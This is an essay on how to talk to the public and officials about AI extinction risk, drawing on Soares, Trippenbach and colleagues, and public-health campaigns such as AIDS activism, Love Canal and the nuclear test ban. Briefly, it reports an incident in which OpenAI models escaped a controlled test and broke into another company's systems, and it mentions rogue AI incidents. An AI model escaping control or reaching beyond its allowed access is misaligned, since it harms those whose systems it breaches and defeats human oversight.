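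The signatories don't define strong buy-in. It could mean a majority in one country or in most of the world, and a government might measure it by poll or by referendum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' own poll agreed with the *Statement* and 5% favoured the status quo. That suggests the public has not consented to the race. It is weaker evidence of considered support for a ban, since many respondents may have been thinking about superintelligence for the first time. A ban would also hurt people who are counting on the technology, such as patients waiting for a cure, and they could fairly ask for a say too.

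### Shame and courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that many people who understand the danger weaken their case by hiding what they believe. Listeners are very good at reading social cues, he says, so they tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also worry about.

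Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the main problem, which you can do politely. A speaker can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him on other things in the meantime. One of Soares's examples of a courageous sentence is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He even approves of the candour of someone who builds AI in the belief that others would do it worse, but says openly that all the AI companies should ideally shut down.

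His examples of cowardly sentences sound more reasonable. A person whose real fear is superintelligence says we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Another, who thinks disaster is quite likely, says even a very small chance is worth attention because the consequences are so large. Both sentences can be true, and someone who worried most about bioweapons could say the first without being cowardly. They are cowardly here because they hide what the speaker thinks. By this test, a gravely worried person who claims to be "mildly concerned" is also being cowardly.

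One reader noticed that the courageous sentences mostly state what the speaker thinks ("I don't think humanity should be doing it"), which leaves the listener free to disagree, while in the cowardly ones the speaker tends to assume the listener agrees. If that difference matters, some of the benefit Soares attributes to courage may come from not pressuring the listener.

MIRI's communications strategy adds a practical reason to be blunt. A mild warning can't justify a drastic request, so people who hear that AI poses some manageable problems will not support a worldwide halt. Soares thinks that asking for more than the warning justifies also makes listeners suspicious, and that this hurt SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. This reason applies only to speakers who want drastic action.

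His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it was published. He and Yudkowsky sent it to about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also used distant personal connections to reach well-known people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. Nearly all of these people thought the subject important, and most endorsed the book.

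Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. He also says that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. So the endorsements come from people who agreed to read a book with that title and then support it publicly, and many of them were approached through a friend. Soares replies that the endorsements would have been surprising even if he had picked only the best, because such praise is normally impossible to get. That is a fair point about how respectable the subject has become. But nobody sent a milder book to a similar group, so the endorsements can't show that bluntness worked better than caution would have. Experiments that vary the message can make that comparison.

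He also describes a dinner with an elected official, where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had misjudged the official. But the official already held that view, so the story doesn't show that plain speech would persuade someone who didn't.

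One critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had spent years preparing the ground. Both explanations could be true. The effect of Coxon's resignation is also hard to attribute. It got people talking, but it came amid a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company to issue the warning, while someone who raises the subject with friends at dinner gives up nothing comparable.

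The most useful objection came from a commenter whom Soares calls Buck, apparently Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research. He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't see it that way. The listener may wonder whether you think they're an idiot or whether you're an ideologue, and may no longer feel free to ask why you believe the claim. He had been criticised for making this mistake himself in a talk. He advised speakers to state their concerns plainly while acknowledging which parts are harder to accept. He considers "AI is a huge deal" easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

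Soares accepted most of this, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend that something was obvious to them when it wasn't. He objected to specialists who, when an official asks how bad things are, get lost in whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90% and never mention that either figure is outrageous. Another commenter, who took the 25% view, explained why they couldn't simply say that the race should stop. Some ways of stopping it might make things worse, much as Iranian leftists were right that the Shah's rule was intolerable but got a revolution they hadn't wanted. A third person thought such caution often misleads listeners into concluding that the specialist wants AI development to continue, when the specialist would gladly stop it if there were a safe way to do so. Specialists in that position can say both that they would stop if it were safe and that some ways of stopping might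 make things worse.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By MIRI's own account, reviewers were often polarised, several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, and it remained to be seen whether any action would follow. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to be careful with such reports. Moderates in AI safety and the people at MIRI both say what they honestly believe, but both also happen to think their own message is better public relations.

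## The case for starting with nearer harms

Some campaigners agree that governments won't act on AI without public pressure, but doubt that warnings about extinction will produce it. They would start with harms people can already picture, such as losing a job, a child growing attached to a chatbot, or a data centre being built nearby. They would raise extinction risk later, or privately with officials.

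*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with nearer harms. Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public attitudes to AI. The paper points out that most people want strong rules on AI but rank it well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When people give an issue so little weight in how they vote or act, companies and political insiders mostly decide what happens.

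They thought three years of prominent warnings about extinction had barely changed this. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches rose only in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with ChatGPT.

In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI, so the nearer harms don't seem to worry many more people than loss of control does. The case for starting with them is that they are more likely to get people to act. The evidence for this is largely a message test in which extinction came last of six themes.

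### Three barriers

The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more firmly to what they already believe and dismissing the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then provoke this reaction.

Second, people are bad at judging exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but anyone who expects it to grow by the same amount each year as it did in the first will predict 11 times. AI progress could speed up in a similar way if each generation of AI helps to build the next. People who expect steady progress will find a story about superintelligence within a few years unrealistic and see no reason to hurry.

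The third barrier is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Most have had a job, and many have a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give people something to compare it with, but they also make it look like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues use this barrier to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move the public. Many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

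Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The first and third barriers also seem to conflict, since extinction is supposedly both too personal to think about and not personal enough. Both could be true of someone who dreads death but can't imagine software causing it. But Adam Raine's story is also about death, and it drew a great deal of public interest, which suggests the main problem is that listeners can't picture how AI would kill them.

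If so, the trouble may have eased since 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, an incident described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Speakers can now point to a real event, although nobody died in it.

### The public pushes and experts write the rules

Some supporters of this strategy would divide the work between the public and experts. The public would press politicians to address AI by writing to representatives, answering consultations and questioning candidates. Experts would then design effective rules. Elmore had suggested a similar split for protesters.

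The rules might also help with harms other than the one that prompted them. A government that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide could require companies to test models before release, admit independent auditors and accept liability for harm. A regulator could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one political cause, "the environment", though they offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

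### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Supporters of this plan argue that one family's loss led to Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes online platforms responsible for reducing harm to their users. Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in November 2017, after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father campaigned publicly, and in 2023 Parliament passed the law, which also covers terrorism, fraudulent advertising and much else.

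The dates don't quite fit, because the government had opened a consultation on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly died. It already covered a code of practice for social media companies, transparency reports and a levy, according to the IWF's *Internet Safety Strategy green paper published today* (2017).

Experts then supplied the law's central idea. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK, proposed giving social media companies a duty of care like the one in health and safety law, enforced by an independent regulator. A year later the government put this at the core of its plans (Davidson, *Online safety and Carnegie UK*, 2023). Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible at the time, told a House of Lords inquiry that Woods and Perrin had persuaded him (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

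The family's campaign made a difference. In early 2019 Molly's father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had "helped kill my daughter". According to the law firm Leigh Day, the health secretary wrote to six technology companies that January and said the government's plans would cover suicide and self-harm content. In 2022, when the bill was already before Parliament, a coroner found that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Bereaved families, including Molly's, also fought for parents' right to get information from companies after a child's death, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Online Safety Act fact sheet* (2025).

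The public and the experts divided the work, but the experts had a plan before most of the public pressure arrived. For AI, that would mean writing workable rules now, while few people are asking for them.

The Act's results so far are disappointing. Ofcom, the regulator, found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties took effect. Wright told the Lords that new harms might be appearing as fast as Ofcom dealt with old ones. Woods said she had misjudged how far Ofcom would go without explicit instructions. She noted that its codes concentrate on removing content and checking ages, both of which the Act names. Her account suggests that a regulator may not extend powers won for one harm to another.

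AI chatbots have already tested that hope. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. The government then asked Parliament for wide powers to amend the Act, as Yan (2026) reported in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. Extending an existing law was probably easier than starting again, but ministers still had to return to Parliament to do it.

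Public pressure can also produce rules that experts advised against. Hand writes in *Three quarters of Brits back tougher online safety laws* that the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up after Molly's death, cautioned against banning under-16s from social media. By July 2026 the government had announced such a ban, due to start in spring 2027.

### Will the support carry over?

Leicht's worry about capture applies here too, since people who come to care about children and chatbots may never support measures against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this and warn that a campaign could end in shallow measures such as parental controls.

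Events in Britain give some reason for the worry. On 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring technology companies to build protections for children into phones and tablets. The next item of business listed in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) was artificial superintelligence. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill had no government backing and Britain still had no general AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, despite years of concern about children online.

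There is better evidence for carry-over in the United States. Child-safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers helped defeat two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, as Carson (2026) describes in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. Brad Carson, a former congressman, runs a group that campaigns for AI rules, so he has reason to value such alliances. But the victories left room for state laws on the most advanced models, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require safety plans and incident reports. People who cared mainly about children or copyright helped protect those laws without having to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

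The same alliance can split when politicians offer its members different things. In June 2026 the White House and Senate Republicans were discussing a package that would pair child-safety bills with limits on state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers, but would exempt protections for minors. That would satisfy many parents while removing the state powers that matter most for catastrophic risk. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

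Supporters reply that campaigners can link nearer harms to larger risks themselves, by presenting each harm as a sign that companies release products nobody has properly checked. They add that safer chatbots would be worth having anyway. Both replies are reasonable, but they most strongly support testing, audits and reporting, which help with both nearer harms and larger risks. Protecting teenagers from chatbots doesn't require a worldwide halt to superintelligence, so campaigners who want a halt will have to argue for it separately.

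### Aiming at the actual danger

The other main objection comes from Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argues that society won't stop a race to superintelligence if it doesn't know the race is happening. He grants that some of the issues overlap, but argues that the right response to deepfakes or even AI-assisted bioterrorism is very different from the right one for superintelligence. He had watched acquaintances in policy promote such issues for years, and as far as he could tell, none of it had led to anything that would prevent superintelligence.

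He also thinks there may be no time to move people step by step from worrying about familiar problems to worrying about extinction. He expects the approach to damage trust, because people tend to argue badly for things they consider secondary, and listeners notice.

Supporters of starting with nearer harms can answer that Soares draws mostly on conversations with officials, while they are trying to persuade millions of voters. An official can spend an hour on how a superintelligence might escape control, and can ask questions. Both sides could be right about their own audience. If so, campaigners would talk about extinction with ministers and about jobs in public, although voters will sometimes hear what campaigners told ministers.

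The direct approach has had some success with officials. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was in danger of outrunning human control, and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. He cited advice from the AI Security Institute and the growing prospect of AI building better AI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He evidently didn't need a nearer harm to interest him in the subject. But a summit goal is far from being a law, and he may still need voters' support to pass one.

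The argument about time doesn't clearly favour either side. Starting with nearer harms takes longer if campaigners have to win people over one issue at a time, but it could be quicker if they join groups that already have members and friendly legislators.

### The dispute over allies

By 2026 the argument had shifted from which harm to mention first to whom to work with. John Sherman, the former television producer, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wanted AI safety groups to actively seek out people worried about their children or a local data centre. Alex McCoy, the political organiser, called such worries "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering too much power. He thought AI safety groups would never match the industry's money without allies.

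*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from the same year, makes the opposite case. The writer imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She goes on television to warn people but keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid. The writer wants campaigners to stick to "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and limits on computing power, and drop "hobby" politics, such as their opinions on immigration or the Middle East.

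The writer's main example is climate change, which had a universal message but still became a left-wing cause in America. Industries spent billions over several decades to make it seem partisan, and activists helped them by taking up other progressive causes as well. It is hard to tell how much the activists' lack of discipline mattered, since the industries would have fought them anyway.

One commenter thought AI safety had lost far more by keeping away from the left. The commenter argued that people with left-wing instincts would have distrusted the profit motive and been slower to join AI companies. The essay's writer answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, so the left is an odd ally for people who think AI may be too powerful to control. The writer added that Republicans held power, so a left-wing movement would struggle to get anything passed.

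The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A chatbot that harms a child is an AI problem, unlike zoning, so the asteroid argument doesn't rule out working on it. The risk comes from joining a broad political camp and taking on all its positions. Groups can avoid that by working together on a single bill, as the opponents of federal override did. Child safety is also a fairly safe subject for such cooperation in Britain, where Hand reports that 93% of Labour voters and 92% of Reform UK supporters worry about online safety.

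### Real concern and bait

Soares's warning about trust applies mainly to people who care little about chatbots but say they're worried about what chatbots do to teenagers, to get the listener interested before moving on to superintelligence. It applies less to people who are worried about teenagers, even if they also worry about extinction. Many people who campaign on jobs or children don't believe AI poses an extinction risk at all, so they have no larger fear to hide.

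A person who cares about teenagers will count a good child-safety law as a success, even if it does nothing about superintelligence. But the law is a problem for someone who brings up teenagers only to get people to listen to warnings about superintelligence, because it removes the reason they were listening.

Even a sincere campaigner may face a hard choice if Congress offers child safety protections in exchange for weaker state rules on dangerous models. Anyone who fears extinction most would probably have to oppose the deal, even if their allies had wanted it for years. Those allies will be more understanding if they knew from the start that the campaigner feared extinction more.

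## Which kind of public-health problem AI risk resembles

The 2022 commenter who saw no use in warning a mother-in-law about AI divided dangers into two groups. Some, such as AIDS and groundwater pollution, call for care from everybody. Others, such as nuclear war and gain-of-function research, need a few full-time specialists. This assumes that health messages are meant to make the listener more careful. Many are, but others have a different purpose, and the histories of the four examples don't fit the two groups well.

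### Four kinds of message

A behaviour-change message, such as advice to use condoms, asks people to protect themselves or others by changing what they do, so it must name the danger, offer a precaution that works, and convince people that they can manage it. Gay community groups in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco did this well early in the AIDS epidemic. They talked frankly about sex, presented safer sex as normal, and brought down infection rates among gay men within three years, according to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* (Padamsee, 2018). Nobody can give comparable advice about AI. Someone who stops using chatbots, for example, is no safer from extinction.

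A policy-support message asks people to back a rule or a public measure, such as a smoke-free law. A bartender who doesn't smoke can't escape her customers' smoke without quitting her job, so knowing that it causes cancer does little to protect her. Legislators have to act, with voters' support. The message must therefore explain who is harming whom, which rule would stop it, and how to support that rule. Most public warnings about AI extinction are policy-support messages, but they often stop after describing the danger. For example, the LessWrong sceptic's parents understood the situation, but the sceptic couldn't say what they should do about it.

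An emergency warning goes to everyone in danger at once, for example when an epidemic reaches a city. Residents have to act within hours or days. They need to know what has happened, where, what to do now, what officials are still unsure of, and when they will hear more. "Everyone will die" is as urgent as an emergency warning but gives no date or immediate instructions, and people can't stay on alert for years. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, an emergency warning might make sense, though it would mostly concern governments and the people who run data centres.

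Other messages recruit experts or direct them to a problem. In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that five young gay men in Los Angeles had a rare pneumonia, and a month later it reported 26 more cases there and in San Francisco and New York. Anthony Fauci, who later led much of the American research on AIDS, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* (Lederman and Greenspan, 2024) that the July report changed the direction of his life. He handed over a successful project on other diseases, and his mentors told him he was being foolish. An expert needs evidence that a new problem exists and some idea of what work it requires, but doesn't need a slogan. Someone who talks about AI risk can't always predict which acquaintances will be useful.

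### Sick individuals and whole populations

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew a distinction that helps in deciding whom to address about AI risk. Doctors usually ask why a particular patient fell ill. Rose thought they should also ask why a population has so much of a disease, because the answer may be different. Blood pressure varies about as much among London civil servants as among Kenyan nomads. The variation within each group is mainly genetic, but the Londoners' pressures are higher as a group. A researcher could learn exactly why one civil servant has higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure is common in London and absent among the nomads.

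Each question leads to its own kind of prevention. Under the high-risk strategy, doctors screen people and treat those at highest risk. Under the population strategy, a government or a change in social habits lowers the risk a little for everybody. Rose argued for the population strategy on the grounds that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In his figures on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for 13%.

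AI looks like a problem suited to the high-risk strategy, since a few companies build the most advanced systems. The commenter was right that Rose's lesson from Down's syndrome doesn't apply, because a hundred million people using chatbots a little more carefully would hardly change the risk of extinction.

An AI company only partly resembles a high-risk patient. Rose's trial of anti-smoking advice selected smokers who already showed signs of heart or lung trouble, and many quit because they had a special reason to. An AI company has a weaker reason to stop. Its staff would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, but it keeps the profits if nothing goes wrong, and most of the people it endangers have no share in them.

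Rose also criticised the high-risk strategy because it leaves the underlying causes in place, so doctors have to repeat it in every generation. Persuading a single AI company to be careful has the same weakness if its rivals carry on as before. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, explains Rose's point with a village that has dirty water. Studying why only some children there fall ill might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing the village with healthier ones might lead to engineering works that give everyone a clean supply. A law that bound every AI developer would be the equivalent of the engineering works. This supports dealing with the danger at its source, but it doesn't follow that specialists can do so alone, because even when engineers can design a water supply, other people have to agree to pay for it.

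Population measures have a drawback that Rose called the prevention paradox. Measures such as seat belts do a great deal of good overall but offer little to each person, so people have little motivation to take part. The paradox applies only loosely to AI. A rule for developers wouldn't require ordinary people to do anything every day, although it might delay new medicines. If the danger is as great as campaigners think, each person would also gain a lot from the rule. People still have little motivation to campaign for it, because one more letter to a legislator barely changes the chance of getting it.

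### AIDS

Safer sex saved lives, so AIDS is a reasonable example of a problem where individual care matters. But some people could take care only if a government helped, such as drug users who needed a supply of clean needles. In 1988 Britain permanently authorised national needle exchanges after successful pilots, and the same year the US Congress banned federal money for them. Padamsee puts the HIV infection rate among people who inject drugs at under 3% in Britain and over 15% in the United States. Researchers generally agree that the exchanges helped, though it is hard to prove how much.

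Precautions also did nothing for people who already had the virus and needed drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take years to approve one, and as recently as the 1970s patients played almost no part in its decisions. *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century* (Grossman, 2015) describes how that changed. In 1986, under pressure from AIDS groups, the agency let some patients take the drug AZT outside formal trials, and in 1987 it approved AZT without the usual large final trials. On 11 October 1988 about 1,500 protesters from ACT UP, a direct-action group, disrupted the FDA's headquarters. Eight days later the agency issued a rule letting it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage trials. In 1991 it approved another drug, ddI, on early signs that the drug was working, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer, and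 the next year it made that approach a formal rule. Congress put versions of these reforms into law in 1997.

Eight days is very little time to write a federal regulation, so the FDA had presumably started work before the protest. The activists also had help from conservatives who wanted less drug regulation in general. But patients with a fatal disease won the faster approval that drug companies had wanted for years. The companies had got nowhere against consumer groups and their allies in Congress, according to an article in the policy journal The Public Interest.

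A small group of activists who had made themselves experts did much of the detailed negotiation. The sociologist Epstein (1995) follows several of them in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*. One, Mark Harrington, had studied German art and film and worked in a coffee house. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. A virologist who heard his first lecture to researchers said he would have punished a medical student for giving it, but came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. The activists often took up arguments that scientists were already having among themselves, such as whether trials should admit only patients who had taken no other drugs.

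Epstein thinks AIDS activists succeeded partly because they could speak the researchers' language and partly because they could bring out hundreds or thousands of angry demonstrators. Fauci says officials at first told patients that the scientists knew best. When the activists began attacking him personally, he decided to listen and found that their demands made sense. Researchers also needed patients' cooperation, since a trial fails if patients won't join it or secretly take other drugs.

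Edgar and Rothman's *New Rules for New Drugs* (1990) already described a shift in drug regulation from minimising risk to getting new treatments out faster. Historians and legal scholars largely agree that activists helped bring it about. The shift's effect on patients' health is harder to judge. *Access Versus Answers*, by the activist organisation Treatment Action Group, describes how 16,000 people took ddI outside the main trials, and suggests that a much larger trial could have shown in six months, rather than three years, whether the drug helped.

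AIDS activists without scientific credentials changed some very technical rules, and a few of them became specialists because the danger had alarmed them. That counts against drawing a firm line between specialists and everyone else. But the activists were asking a regulator for earlier access to drugs, while campaigners who want AI companies to slow down face an industry that would lose money by agreeing.

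### Love Canal

The commenter's example of groundwater pollution was a person dumping used motor oil in the backyard. In the best-known American case, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped industrial waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, from 1942 to 1953. By the late 1970s, groundwater contaminated with more than 80 chemicals was seeping into nearby properties, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's history, *Superfund's 40th Anniversary*. Families could move away, but they could not have kept the chemicals out by being careful at home.

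The residents organised, and Lois Gibbs, a homeowner with young children, became their best-known leader. Black tenants of a nearby housing project campaigned too, though Gibbs later told PBS that the news coverage had left them out. President Carter declared an emergency in 1978, and more than 900 families eventually moved. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which funds the cleanup of dangerous sites and makes the companies responsible pay.

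Specialists had been working on something similar for years. Phil Cummings, a Senate aide who helped draft the law, said in a 2005 interview published by the EPA (2015) that every Congress since at least 1974 had worked on bills to create a fund for spills of oil, and sometimes of other hazardous substances. When Love Canal became national news, politicians first wanted to help just that site. Cummings and his colleagues collected reports of leaks and dumps from all over the country and wrote a much broader bill. Gibbs and people from other polluted places then testified at hearings, mostly about what had happened to their children. Cummings said the hearings almost always made him cry, and he thought they had helped win over committee members who were less enthusiastic at first.

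Accounts of who deserves credit for the law differ, partly depending on who gives them. Gibbs told the EPA that her community was the impetus for it. Levin Center's *Love Canal* (2022), from an institute devoted to congressional oversight, attributes it to congressional investigations. SUNY Geneseo's *Love Canal* describes lawmakers using the publicity to push for legislation. These accounts are compatible. Congress already had bills before the residents became famous but had not passed them, and the residents could not have turned their cause into a national liability law by themselves. The campaign for Britain's Online Safety Act followed much the same pattern.

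Superfund made people more careful by exposing companies to cleanup costs, and Cummings was proudest of this effect. The hearings had taught him that injured families couldn't stand up to chemical companies in court, so he wanted the law to create a "muscular plaintiff", as he put it, with the means to pursue the companies.

He also remembered that nobody knew the extent of groundwater contamination while Congress was writing the law. The programme now concentrates on it, which it can do because the staff defined a "release into the environment" as broadly as the Constitution allowed. People who hope that a law about chatbots and children could later cover more dangerous systems might learn from this. Public anger about one visible harm can produce powers useful against a less familiar one, if somebody drafts them broadly enough.

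### Nuclear war

The commenter was right that a few people worked on nuclear war full time, but millions of others marched against the weapons, signed petitions and voted.

The protests of the 1950s were mainly about nuclear testing. Each large explosion in the open air spread radioactive dust, including strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. It settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis, among them the biologist Barry Commoner and the physician Louise Reiss, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The survey eventually collected about 300,000. In 1961 Reiss reported in *Science* that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen during the early 1950s.

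The survey let ordinary people take part in research and measured a danger they couldn't see. Parents could understand its finding that fallout had reached children's mouths, though it didn't show that any particular child would get cancer, and government scientists disputed how harmful such small doses were. Meanwhile the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists, and the movement Women Strike for Peace organised demonstrations in dozens of American cities.

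Other specialists examined whether a ban could be enforced. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War studied how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground explosions remained hard to tell from earthquakes, and governments could not agree on inspections. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

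Lawrence Wittner, a leading historian of the anti-nuclear movement, gives protesters a large share of the credit for the treaty. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Pauling and the peace groups with moving Kennedy towards it. Other accounts put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy also helped build public support himself. He worried about getting the treaty through the Senate and encouraged the magazine editor Norman Cousins to organise a campaign for it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

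Campaigners had drawn people in by warning about fallout in children's teeth, and the treaty largely ended the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests. It did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and most of the public lost interest.

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze campaign of the 1980s targeted the weapons themselves. Randall Forsberg, a specialist in defence policy, wrote its founding proposal in 1980, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. The demand was short enough to put on a ballot, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that considered them. Doctors told the public that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear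 war, so the war had to be prevented. This public-health message drew crowds even though it gave people no advice on protecting themselves.

President Reagan opposed the freeze, the Senate rejected it, and he won re-election easily in 1984. Three years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Wittner believes the movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Others emphasise Gorbachev's reforms, or Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. It is difficult to say how much the protests contributed, but they may have made this agreement easier to reach even though they failed to win a freeze.

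### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research is the commenter's best example, at least until 2020. In 2011 news broke that two laboratories had altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought such work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while others feared it might start one.

A series of accidents in the summer of 2014 made the dispute more urgent. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a government storeroom. That July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until researchers had properly weighed the risks. Another group defended the experiments. In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza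 and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

Specialists had won a pause in three months without a mass movement, although reports of the accidents probably helped. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and allowed funding to resume after case-by-case review.

The Covid pandemic brought the subject to a much larger audience. Many people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, a claim that remains disputed. Gain-of-function research became an issue in party politics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy, and the National Institutes of Health suspended some research the next month. The administration missed its own deadline for the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

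The policy finally came out on 28 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of dangerous pathogens, while the new policy defines the research it covers by what an experiment could lead to. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment. Federal agencies may not fund work that meets the definition and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects need an assessment of risks and benefits before further review, and a new independent board will serve all the agencies. Agencies had until late November to publish guidance on applying the policy.

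Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease experts think the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore find support in this history. Scientists working mostly among themselves obtained a narrow, temporary measure. Stronger restrictions came after the subject became politically important, but many of the people who know most about viruses dislike them. The events are too recent for historians to have settled how much public suspicion mattered compared with the preferences of a few officials.

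The new policy also deals with a problem Leicht saw in AI campaigning, which is that fixed demands go out of date. A rule about outcomes can cover experiments nobody has thought of yet, although researchers may argue about whether it applies. AI policy could borrow that idea, but not the means of enforcement. The American government funds much of the country's research on pathogens and can stop a project by refusing a grant, whereas private investors fund most advanced AI. The policy sets up a group to monitor developments in AI in biology but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

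### The nearest match

AI risk is most like industrial pollution, with stakes closer to those of nuclear war. A few organisations create the danger, and other people can't avoid it by being careful. The commenter considered only problems that everyone solves by behaving well and problems that specialists solve for everyone, which leaves out this kind. At Love Canal and in the campaign against nuclear tests, specialists worked out a remedy and the public helped get governments to adopt it. If AI is similar, most people need to be asked to support policies rather than to be careful, and people with relevant skills need to hear what work is available.

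The comparison has limits, because almost every health campaign can give people something to do for themselves, even if it doesn't help much. The Kennedy administration encouraged families to build fallout shelters, and people at Love Canal could at least leave. Individuals have no similar way to shelter from or escape a superintelligence, so those who are frightened of AI can only try to influence somebody else, which is slower and gives no feeling of safety.

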